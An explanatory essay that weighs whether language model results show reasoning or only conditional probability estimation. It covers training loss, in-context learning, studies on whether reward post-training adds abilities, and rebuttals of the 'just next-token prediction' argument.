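# Do language model results show reasoning? Conditional probability estimation as the rival explanation, and how to test it

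## What a language model does, and why its output is read as reasoning

A large language model is a computer program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text. Other software uses those estimates to produce an essay, a translation or the answer to a question. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. Many of their answers are correct, including answers to problems that people solve by reasoning, and researchers disagree about what the correct answers show.

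Suppose someone types "All humans are mortal and Socrates is human therefore", and the model continues "Socrates is mortal". One description is that the model worked out the conclusion from the premises. Another is that it produced the likely continuation, because the syllogism is a stock example in logic textbooks and those words normally come next. On the second description, the model estimated a conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing given another (here, of the next piece of text given all the text before it). Both descriptions fit the output, so we can't tell from the output alone which is right, or whether they exclude each other.

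"Reasoning" here means reaching an answer by steps that depend on the content of the problem and also work on unfamiliar problems of the same kind. It is usually contrasted with pattern completion, which means producing an answer because it resembles familiar text, without working through the problem.

### How the program produces text

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words, or punctuation marks, and returns a probability for each token that might come next. Strictly speaking, that is all a language model does. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan (2022) calls this component the "bare-bones" model and insists on distinguishing it from the chatbot that contains it, since people use the same name for both.

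To generate text, a surrounding program samples from the model's output. It picks one token at random, giving likelier tokens a better chance, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, describes a simple chatbot as consisting of an inner loop that samples a reply and an outer loop that alternates between the user's input and the program's replies. The same question can get different answers on different runs because the pick is random. Each new token becomes part of the input, so text the model has already produced can change what it produces next.

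A base model is one trained only to predict the next token of existing text. By itself it is poor at conversation because, as Shanahan points out, a question followed directly by its answer is not an especially common pattern in print. Scripts with named speakers are common, so developers could put a few hidden lines of dialogue between a user and a knowledgeable AI agent before the user's words. A helpful reply then became the likely continuation of the script.

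Post-training is later training, by examples or by reward, that changes which outputs the model is likely to produce. Shanahan gives the example of an invented politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public reveres and half despises. A base model might complete "Boris Frump is a" with high praise or with an obscenity. If human raters then reward politically neutral replies, the model becomes more likely to produce something like "a well-known politician".

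"Reasoning model" is the customary name for a model that developers have trained by reward to write intermediate tokens, which many people call a chain of thought, before its final answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* traces the practice to 2022, when researchers found that models answered simple logic and maths problems better if the prompt included a few worked examples, or just an instruction to think step by step. Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, write intermediate tokens without such prompting. The program samples these tokens one at a time and feeds them back into the model like any others, and the name "reasoning model" is not evidence of how the model gets from them to an answer.

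### What a question to a model asks

Shanahan's 2022 paper gives an especially clear version of the second description of the Socrates answer. Suppose a user gives a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and gets back "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan argues that, in an important sense, the user has asked which words are most likely to follow that sequence, given the statistics of a vast body of public text, rather than who walked on the Moon. The model completes "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star" in the same way, and completes a half-sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the destruction of the ring with "the Shire". A reader sees a fact about the physical world, a line of a nursery rhyme and a fact about a novel, but the bare model does the same thing in all three cases.

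He then asks whether knowing that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" is the same as knowing that twinkle twinkle little. The question is meant to make no sense. Likewise, knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" is different from knowing where Burundi is.

Shanahan grants that this argument is harder to make about reasoning than about belief. His case against belief is that the bare model has no access to a world to check its words against. Logic doesn't require that access. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, whatever a squirgle is. So he repeats his redescription, that a model given the Socrates prompt is also only estimating which words are likely to follow, and adds a point about trust. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by fixed logical rules, can be trusted because the steps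 of its computation match the valid steps of the argument. There is no such guarantee for a language model that produces an argument in response to a clever prompt. To trust it fully, he writes, someone would have to reverse engineer it and find a mechanism that follows logic in the same way.

That condition is a sizable concession, because it means such a mechanism might exist. The question "Which words are likely to follow?" describes the task but not how the model carries it out. After two long numbers, a multiplication sign and an equals sign, the likely next tokens are the digits of the product, and if nobody has ever written that calculation down, the model has no text to copy them from. Shanahan himself says that cutting and pasting fragments of training text could not explain how models solve reasoning problems that were never in it. His explanation is that the distribution of human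 text is unimaginably complex, and that a large model may acquire a fairly general mechanism for completing patterns. On this account, it is unclear whether a sufficiently general mechanism of that kind would still contrast with reasoning.

Some readers nonetheless took the paper to say that a chatbot is "just" a next-token predictor and therefore cannot have beliefs. Shanahan rejected that reading in his 2024 note. He explained that the paper was about when it is appropriate to use words such as "belief", and that he should have written that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction rather than "reduced to" it. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) likewise describes current models as surely more than "stochastic parrots", a 2021 label for systems that haphazardly stitch together bits of language from their training data.

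One part of Shanahan's 2022 argument is probably out of date. Post-training then relied mostly on the preferences of human raters, and Shanahan could say that the result was still a model of human text, only slightly skewed. Reasoning models now get much of their reward for answers that a program can check, such as code that runs. They still produce a distribution over next tokens, but it is less obviously a distribution of what people tend to write.

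### The Eliza effect

People credited text-producing programs with thought long before language models existed. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s, held typed conversations like a psychotherapist. The program scanned a sentence for a keyword, split the sentence according to a template for that keyword, and reassembled the pieces by a rule (Weizenbaum, 1966, *ELIZA*). It could turn "I am" followed by any words into "How long have you been" followed by the same words, whatever they meant. It could also turn "It seems that you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you".

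Weizenbaum deliberately cast ELIZA as a therapist. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum wrote that speakers protect this impression by crediting their partner with background knowledge, insights and "reasoning ability", all of which the speakers themselves contribute. Shrager (2024) argues in *ELIZA Reinterpreted* that Weizenbaum had set out to study such misreadings, and that ELIZA's accidental fame as a chatbot obscured this.

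This tendency is now called the "Eliza effect", which Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) define in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. ELIZA is a poor guide to what present systems can do. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) warns of the Eliza effect in ChatGPT's users but notes that ChatGPT is not a simple system like ELIZA. The philosophers Cappelen and Dever argue that the impression of talking to someone wears off quickly with ELIZA but persists with a language model. Freire and colleagues reply that a better performance might only strengthen the effect.

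Both observations seem correct, and they are compatible. The Eliza effect is readers' tendency to see reasoning even when a program is only rearranging keywords. Their impression is therefore weak evidence that a program reasons, but it is not evidence that the program doesn't.

### Wishful mnemonics

Researchers can produce the same effect on themselves by the names they choose. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) called such names "wishful mnemonics" in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, in a passage that Mitchell (2021) quotes at length in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. Programmers who label the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND have assumed what the program was meant to demonstrate, and may mislead themselves and many others. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether the programmer could convince anyone that G0034 implements some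 part of understanding. It may well do so, but the neutral name leaves the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim.

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, extends the complaint to benchmarks, the standard sets of questions on which developers compare models. Researchers name these after the skill they hope to test, such as "reading comprehension" or "general language understanding", but the tests covered only narrow versions of those skills, and programs could pass many of them by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the questions. By 2021 the best programs had outscored people (typically paid online workers) on several benchmarks, and headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Mitchell argues that even when specialists intend such words only as shorthand, the shorthand misleads the public and can shape how the specialists think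 without their noticing.

The Quanta essay applies McDermott's phrase to "reasoning model", "chain of thought" and "thinking tokens". Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, has objected to "thinking" on similar grounds. Under the G0034 treatment, a reasoning model becomes "a model trained with rewards to write more text before it answers". When such a model scores higher on a mathematics test, the result shows that this training and the extra text help. That is true and interesting, but it does not explain the improvement.

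*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2026) measured how widespread the wording is using AnthroScore, which Cheng and colleagues had devised earlier. AnthroScore takes a sentence about something, such as a language model, blanks out the mention of that thing, and uses another language model, RoBERTa, to estimate which pronoun would fit the gap. If "he" or "she" is more likely than "it", the sentence counts as anthropomorphic, meaning that it treats the thing as a person. An abstract counts as anthropomorphic if it contains at least one such sentence.

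Ibrahim and Cheng applied this method to the abstracts of 158,847 computer science papers posted to the preprint server arXiv in 2023 and 2024. The share of anthropomorphic abstracts rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. Among papers about large language models, it rose from over 40% to 48%. In 41,836 abstracts from a computational linguistics archive, the share rose from 5% to 11% between 2007 and 2022. Interpretability, the subfield that studies how models work inside, had one of the highest rates.

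These figures look reliable for the upward trend but not for the level. The paper reports growth of about 150% since 2007, while a rise from 5% to 11% is growth of 120%. Rounding could explain that difference, but it is harder to explain why the paper's graph of the arXiv trend has a scale from 12% to 30% when every arXiv percentage in the text is above 30%. The measure is also affected by the verbs people habitually use about language models, and a high score does not show that the wording is false.

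Ibrahim and Cheng think the field relies too heavily on the wording and neglects approaches with no human analogue, but they do not want researchers to give it up either. They concede that it is often useful because it helps people grasp complicated things intuitively and lets them borrow from psychology. They also credit it with helping to bring about chain-of-thought prompting.

### Clever Hans

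Psychologists who study animals and infants have long dealt with behaviour that can look more intelligent than it is. Mitchell recommended their methods to AI researchers in a keynote at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Her written version, *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, retells the case of Clever Hans.

In 1904, a German horse named Hans was reputed to be the first thinking animal. He tapped his hoof to answer questions about sums, the time on a clock, the identity of a playing card, and the composer of a piece of music. Observers first suspected that his trainer was secretly giving him the answers, but Hans could perform with the trainer absent. An official study that year concluded that his abilities were genuine, and most experts were inclined to agree.

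The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, and also when Hans could not see the questioner's face. Pfungst concluded that the horse could neither count nor read cards. Hans stopped tapping when the questioner's expression changed slightly, which happened when the taps reached the right number. Questioners did not know they were giving this signal, and Pfungst could not stop giving it even when he tried.

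Hans's answers were already right, so a hundred more right answers would have added nothing. Sending the trainer away was a sensible control, but it tested for fraud, and there was none. Pfungst's two controls worked because the rival explanations predicted different results. If Hans could add, for example, he would not need a questioner who knew the answer. Pfungst's account of what Hans was doing also explained both his successes and his failures.

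For a language model, the training text is the closest equivalent to the questioner's face in the Clever Hans experiments. Pfungst could cover the face, but experimenters can't remove the training text during a test because it has already shaped the model. They have to work indirectly, for instance by finding problems whose correct answer differs from the one familiar text suggests.

Controls can also be wrong. Mitchell's second case is a 2007 study in which infants watched a puppet struggle up a hill while one character helped it and another pushed it down. The infants then reached for the helper. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the scenes with the other character, infants preferred that character instead. The original study's first author replied in 2015 that the new scenes might have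 hidden what the climber was trying to do. A replication across 37 laboratories, published in 2024, found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell complains that AI evaluation has far too little of this back-and-forth.

### What is in dispute in late 2026

Doubting that language models reason does not require doubting their results, though the two are sometimes confused. Models of late 2026 solve open research problems. In May 2026, for example, an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit distance problem in geometry. Quanta Magazine reports that nobody denies that such models can produce significant and accurate results, and Kambhampati, one of the harshest critics, spoke of "wondrous times". A model that solves an open problem has also passed a version of Pfungst's first control, since no questioner knew the answer.

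Researchers disagree about how the answers arise and what can be inferred from them. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the model behind the unit distance proof reasons as a human would. Kambhampati's working hypothesis is approximate retrieval, by which he means that the model assembles an answer from similar training examples without copying one exactly. Bubeck also thinks it is more productive to discuss what the models can do than to explain their successes away. He has a point about proofs that others can check line by line, since how the model found a proof doesn't affect whether it is correct. Mitchell replies that people want the right answer for the right reason so that they can trust the system, including in fields where answers are hard to check. Someone who relies on a model for medical or legal advice is mostly relying on answers that nobody will check, to questions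 that were in no benchmark. If they credit the model with reasoning it lacks, they would trust it on unfamiliar cases where it fails, but they would throw away good answers if they wrongly assumed it couldn't reason.

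## How estimating conditional probabilities can yield correct answers

A likely continuation can be false, so anyone who attributes a model's correct answers to conditional probability estimation has to explain why this method produces correct answers so often, even to questions that don't appear in the training text. What training rewards explains much of this.

### From whole texts to next tokens

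The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given all the tokens before it. If each word is one token, then

P(Socrates is mortal) = P(Socrates) × P(is | Socrates) × P(mortal | Socrates is)

where the upright bar means "given". Mathematicians call this the chain rule of probability. It is exact, and it holds for a text of any length:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

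A program that got every next-token probability right would also get the probability of every text right, including every text that consists of a question and its answer. Each of these next-token probabilities depends on all the text that came before, although people sometimes take "next-token prediction" to mean that only the last few words matter.

The oldest way to estimate these probabilities is to count. Shardlow and Przybyła (2022), in *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, trace the method to 1913, when the mathematician Andrey Markov counted how often one letter followed another in a long text. Later programs counted longer runs of tokens, known as n-grams. As contexts get longer, there is soon too little text to count, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs and 125 trillion triples, and most contexts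 of a dozen tokens have occurred once or never. A modern language model calculates the probabilities from the context instead of storing counts. It does this with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are the same for every context.

### What the loss rewards

To train a base model, software runs it over existing text and looks up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The penalty for that token is the negative logarithm of the probability. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.69 and 0.01 costs 4.6, in units called nats. The average penalty over N tokens is the cross-entropy loss:

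loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The software then changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

Take an invented example. In some body of text, "2 + 2 =" comes before "4" in 98 cases out of 100 and before "5" in the other 2. A model that predicts 0.98 and 0.02 has an average loss of

−0.98 × ln 0.98 − 0.02 × ln 0.02 ≈ 0.020 + 0.078 = 0.098 nats.

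A model that predicts 0.90 and 0.10 has a loss of about 0.149. No other prediction beats 0.98 and 0.02, and the reason is general. Write p for the true distribution of the next token in a context and q for the model's. The expected loss then splits into two parts:

−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The first part is the entropy of the text, which the model cannot affect. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p. The divergence is never negative, because ln x is never more than x − 1, so Σ p ln(q/p) is at most Σ q − Σ p, which is zero. It equals zero only when q and p are the same. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) gives essentially this proof that the loss is lowest at the true conditional distribution. In the example, the entropy is 0.098, and the second model's wrong estimate adds 0.051 to the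 loss.

Other penalties share this property, which statisticians call being strictly proper. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) explains why developers nearly always use the logarithm anyway. Alternatives such as the Brier score depend on the probabilities of all possible outputs, which is unworkable for whole sequences, while the logarithm needs only the probability of the output that occurred. According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), it is essentially the only strictly proper score that needs so little. Cross-entropy, the average logarithmic penalty, is also the average length of the code needed to transmit the text if the code is designed around the model's predictions, so a model that predicts better also compresses text better. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) traces this interpretation to Claude Shannon's information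 theory of 1948.

The proof describes the target. With finite text and a finite number of weights, a real model only approaches it.

### Matching text and telling the truth

The 2 cases of "5" might be typing errors, jokes or quotations from *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Training rewards the model for predicting them at the rate they occur. A model that gave "4" a probability of 0.999 would answer the sum more reliably, but its loss would be 0.139, compared with 0.098 for a model that matched the observed rates. This process produces correct answers because most people who write "2 + 2 =" in earnest follow it with "4", and because context helps identify the exceptions. After a page of Orwell, "5" should get a probability much higher than 0.02.

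Some facts are arbitrary, meaning that nothing else in the text settles them, such as a stranger's birthday. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a base model must produce false statements about such facts at a certain rate if its probabilities are calibrated, meaning roughly that they match actual frequencies. The paper found no statistical reason for the same errors on systematic facts such as arithmetic, though models may still get sums wrong. Conversely, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator, which outputs "I don't know" to everything else, would never state a falsehood but would predict text very badly.

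### A sum that nobody has written down

If the text never contains "4817 + 2965 =", counting gives zero cases divided by zero cases, which is not an estimate. The model still returns a probability for every token, because its weights apply to any context, so the estimate has to come from generalisation. If each digit is a token, a model that spreads its probability evenly over the ten digits has a loss of 2.3 nats per digit, or 9.2 for the four digits of the answer. A procedure that adds would have almost no loss on this answer and on every correctly worked sum in the text. Training only for prediction therefore favours adding.

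A model can reach a good estimate in at least three ways. One is to store text, which is enough to complete "2 + 2 =" or name the first person on the Moon. Storage fails for sums of two four-digit numbers, because there are 81 million of them and nearly all are missing from the training text.

A model can also interpolate between similar texts. If it was trained on 4800 + 3000 = 7800 and 4820 + 2960 = 7780, it could give a high probability to an answer that starts with 7 and is close to 7,800. The last digit is easy as well, because the sum of a number ending in 7 and a number ending in 5 always ends in 2. This method would typically produce an answer such as 7792. What Kambhampati calls approximate retrieval is mostly this kind of interpolation.

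Alternatively, the model can compute the answer. The units add up to 12, so the last digit is 2 and 1 carries. Including carries, the tens add up to 8, the hundreds to 17, and the thousands to 7, so the answer is 7782. These steps depend on the digits in the problem, and the same method works for any other pair of numbers.

The boundary between interpolating and following a procedure is blurry, since a rule about final digits is already a small piece of computation. Methods that give the same probabilities also have the same loss. But the methods fail in different ways: stored text can't supply the answer to an unseen sum, interpolation tends to produce near misses, and a faulty procedure makes errors that follow from the fault, such as dropping every carry.

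Training does not always find a procedure that would lower the loss. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2026) trained small models to find the parity of 50 numbers, each +1 or −1, which is their product. A quarter of the training sequences showed the running product step by step, and the rest gave only the answer. After about 12.8 million sequences, the model's most probable response was still a bare answer, and it was right about half the time, no better than chance. A model of this kind is big enough to represent parity, but it would have needed far more examples to learn it from bare answers.

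### Learning a task from the prompt

Estimation can also explain how a model picks up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. In 2021 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that it is implicit Bayesian inference. Documents have hidden properties, such as a topic or a format, and a good predictor of text has to work out from the beginning of a document which properties it has. A prompt with examples is a strange sort of document, and the same inference applies:

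P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

where the sum runs over the possible tasks.

Suppose a prompt uses the sign # for an unknown operation, which in the training text means addition 70% of the time and multiplication 30%. The example "2 # 2 = 4" fits both, so after "5 # 3 =" the model should assign probability 0.7 to "8" and 0.3 to "15". Now suppose the prompt also includes "3 # 2 = 6". If an author using # for multiplication would write that 98% of the time, and one using it for addition would write it by mistake 1% of the time, the probability of multiplication rises to 0.294/0.301, or about 98%, and "15" becomes the likely answer. The model has inferred what kind of document it is in, although it looks as if it has learned what # means.

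Xie and colleagues proved a version of this for artificial text from a mixture of simple random generators, and small models trained on such text did learn in context. Later work supports the idea only in part, and implicit Bayesian inference now looks like a useful idealisation rather than an accurate description of how language models work. In 2023 Allan Raventós and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, on regression problems. With few distinct training tasks, the models behaved like Bayesian estimators that knew only those tasks. With enough variety, they solved new tasks that such an estimator would have got wrong. In 2024 Fabian Falck and colleagues tested large language models for consistency conditions that any Bayesian predictor must meet, and found violations.

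It also explains less than it seems to. Inferring that # means multiplication is one factor in the formula. The other factor is the probability of "15" given multiplication, and the model still has to get that from storage, interpolation or computation. (Bayes' rule has a further implication, that answers common in text will attract a model even where they are wrong.)

### From estimator to policy

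Post-training by examples keeps the cross-entropy loss and changes the text. The model now estimates which token would come next in the developer's demonstrations. Training by reward changes the goal itself. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, describe the model at this stage as a policy, the term in reinforcement learning for a rule that selects actions. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and a checking program gives a reward r to the finished response, for instance 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. Training seeks the policy π that maximises the average of

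r/c − D(π ‖ π_ref)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model as it was before reward training, π_ref, and c is a constant that sets how much the reward counts. The second term keeps the model from drifting into gibberish that happens to earn rewards.

By a standard result, the best policy for this objective multiplies each response's old probability by e^(r/c), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. If c is 0.1, a correct response's probability is multiplied by about 22,000 before rescaling. The probability of "5" after "2 + 2 =" falls from 2 in 100 to about one in a million. If the old model got 4817 + 2965 right once in a thousand attempts, the new one gets it right 96% of the time. A correct response that had a probability of one in a trillion remains practically impossible. Real training doesn't reach this optimum, and some developers drop the second term,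 but the calculation illustrates the kind of change to expect.

After reinforcement learning, a language model still computes conditional probabilities, but they are probabilities of what the model itself will output. They no longer estimate how often anything occurs in a body of text. OpenAI's data on GPT-4, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show that the base model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The essay *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* regards this as a loss. It argues that if someone asks ChatGPT for a plausible news article from 2030, they can't tell whether the result extrapolates from real news or is text that training made to sound helpful.

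Before reward training, the parity models were well calibrated about length. When sampled at random, they wrote out the running product a quarter of the time, just as the training sequences did. Those long responses were right and the short ones were right half the time, so overall accuracy was 62.5%. Tsilivis and colleagues then rewarded correct final answers. Long responses earned more rewards, so their share grew, and after a few rounds the models wrote out the steps every time and reached 100%. They now calculated parity far better but matched the training text less well, since three quarters of its answers were short. "It only estimates which words are likely to follow" is a fair description of the earlier models' training, but it describes the later models poorly.

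### Does reward training add abilities?

In the parity experiment, the training text already contained the full procedure, and reward training made it the default. Researchers have disputed since 2025 whether reward training ever does more than that. Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. A large k reveals rare successes. For example, a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

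Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reward training on mathematics, code and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when k, the number of attempts per problem, was small. As k rose into the tens and hundreds, the base models caught up and then solved more. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while pass@256 fell. The paper concludes that reward training makes a model find its existing solutions more efficiently but lose some of them. Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, improved results across all values of k.

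The base model's correct answers could be lucky guesses. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 blind guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read through the base model's rare successes on one year's AIME and found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. They also saw the same pattern in code, where guessing hardly ever passes the tests. Luck therefore doesn't explain the finding, though they checked few problems by hand. Their other argument, that the base model gives the trained model's solutions a high probability, is weaker because they measured this on only two problems.

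Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found the same convergence on 120 AIME problems. Reward training raised a small model's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%, but at 256 attempts the two versions were nearly equal, at 61.6% and 61.4%. They then let the base model write, substituting the trained model's top choice of token only where it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just forcing the base model to open with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain. The trained model also often writes "Wait" to good effect, but inserting it by rule at fixed points cut the base model's accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%.

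Every substituted token changes the text from which the base model continues, and the hybrid's responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's, so the 4% doesn't prove that reward training is superficial. At 256 attempts the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, clearly more than the trained model and probably more than the base model. The trained model's choices were evidently more useful than its own score at that budget suggests. The paper doesn't claim that they led to solutions the base model could never have produced.

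Reward training might be limited to what the model can already do. A common method, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that if every response fails, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. In their experiments on five models, reward training alone lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points. When they first trained the models on a teacher's solutions to a few problems at the edge of their ability, and then applied rewards, average pass@256 ended 9.8 points above the base models. This is good evidence that training can raise the limit, although some of the gain came from the teacher's solutions.

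Clay and colleagues tested the same limit by rewarding models for producing a film quotation. A model that already produced it about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, but one that started at about 0.5% never did. The limit disappeared when they replaced the all-or-nothing reward with partial credit for coming close. So the limit comes from sparse rewards, and reward training with partial credit can teach a response that the base model almost never gives.

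The best evidence for new abilities comes from artificial tasks whose training text researchers control. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings by fixed rules, one rule at a time. They then rewarded it for reaching the right final symbol on problems too long to finish one step at a time within the permitted output. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved no problems in 1,024 attempts, while the reward-trained model solved some within 16 attempts. It had begun to merge steps, so that given the rules "ae becomes c" and "bc becomes a", for example, it would turn "bae" into "a" in one step. No merged step had appeared in its training text, and the reward didn't depend on whether intermediate steps were valid.

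They repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. The model applied its merged steps correctly to circuits with new variable names. It also used one type of merged step that no training problem had required, and did so correctly in 7 out of 9 circuits. By this report's working definition, this is some evidence of reasoning. However, the output limit created the difficulty, so the base model may have been able to solve the problems by a longer route that did not fit within the limit.

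Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They trained a base model on invented word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reward training never improved its pass@128 on problems of that length, but it did on longer ones, provided that the practice problems had 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the model could do reliably. They counted a solution as correct only if both the steps and the final answer were right, which rules out lucky guesses. Standard mathematics benchmarks resemble material that is common in base models' training data, which would explain why Yue and colleagues found no expansion there.

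The evidence from chess is more mixed. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that on easy puzzles, reward training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes strengthened wrong moves and sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had been "nearly absent", meaning below 5%. But a move with a 4% probability would turn up in most sets of 64 attempts, so much of the increase in correct moves could still be amplification of moves the model already produced.

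Some of the disagreement is about the word "new". If a solution has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time, it will produce the whole solution about once in a million attempts, too rarely for any practical test to find. If reward training on shorter problems raises each step to 95%, the whole solution succeeds 36% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues on similar grounds that reward training creates new abilities, because improvements in solvable sub-tasks build up into complex solutions that were absent before. Others could call the same training run sharpening. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the question can't be answered until one specifies what the base model can do, both on whole solutions and on the separate skills they require. Some of Qu's small models performed every step reliably but still learned nothing from rewards,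 because they never sampled a complete solution.

The evidence so far suggests that reward training mostly amplifies existing abilities on familiar kinds of problem, but that it can add new ones where a model already has the component skills and some of its attempts succeed. The models in these experiments had at most 32 billion weights, and leading laboratories presumably use far more reward training than these studies did, so the balance may differ in the strongest systems.

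Either way, the dispute is about where an ability came from. The finding by Yue and colleagues, which people sometimes cite as evidence that reasoning models don't reason, can be read at least as easily as evidence that they do. If a base model can already write valid solutions to hard problems, it acquired whatever produces them by learning to predict text.

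## Stating the claim: when a next-token predictor would count as reasoning

Many people think that learning to predict text is exactly what rules reasoning out. Their argument is short:

1. A language model only predicts the next token.
2. Nothing that only predicts the next token reasons.
3. So a language model does not reason.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. People use "only predicts the next token" in several ways, and which premise looks weak depends on the meaning they intend.

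When people say that a language model only predicts the next token, they sometimes mean that it was trained only to do so. That is true of a base model, but nearly every chatbot now in use has also had post-training. The argument also depends on the assumption that training for a simple goal always produces a system that does only simple things.

People who call a language model a next-token predictor are sometimes describing its output. Every language model outputs only a probability for each possible next token, even after reward training. But the form of the output is little guide to how the model computed it. A chess program, for example, outputs only its next move, though it may look many moves ahead to choose it.

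Or they mean that the model's inner workings produce its probabilities only by some shallow method, such as matching the prompt to stored phrases. A model like that wouldn't reason, almost by definition, but whether language models are like that is what's in dispute. The argument persuades mainly because readers accept the premise as a fact about training or output, where it is easy to check, and then draw a conclusion about the inner workings.

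*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) separates two technical complaints that critics conflate. The first is that a model generating one token at a time can't take a token back, so errors might accumulate. At 99% accuracy per token, with independent errors, only 37% of 100-token answers would be free of mistakes. This complaint is weaker because a model can write that it has made a mistake and continue from there. The second complaint is about training, in which the model always sees the correct earlier tokens. The paper describes a failure that it attributes to this way of training, not to the type of network. This complaint is more serious because it concerns what a model learns, but it applies only to particular tasks. The paper also cites work in which otherwise unlearnable tasks became learnable once the training text showed the intermediate steps.

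### Simple goals and complicated systems

Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) challenge the assumption about training in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*. They use the mocking name "Justaism" for arguments of the form "it's just a next-token predictor", and answer with a parody in which humans are "just next-child producers" because evolution selects for leaving descendants. Nobody concludes from this that humans can't think. A process with a simple goal can produce a complicated system if complicated systems do better at the goal.

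Hussain and colleagues admit evolution and training differ. Our ancestors' environment may have been richer than a body of online text, and competition for resources may have mattered. Still, people wrote the training text for reasons, so a model that somehow represented those reasons would predict the text better. Hussain and colleagues also point to prominent theories that the brain works largely by prediction. Anyone who thinks prediction can never amount to thinking would have to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to people.

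The parody works against the assumption, but selection for offspring can produce species with or without reasoning, and most, such as barnacles, don't reason. Next-token prediction also leaves both outcomes possible. Learning to add would lower a model's loss, but so would learning to calculate parity, and the small parity models described earlier didn't learn to do that from bare answers. Hussain and colleagues draw the suitably modest conclusion that more research is needed on whether next-token prediction enables or precludes cognition.

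In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for arguing that a system can't have some cognitive capacity because its operations are merely statistical calculations, linear algebra or next-token predictions. By the same argument, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and brain activity couldn't produce cognition because it is a collection of neural firings.

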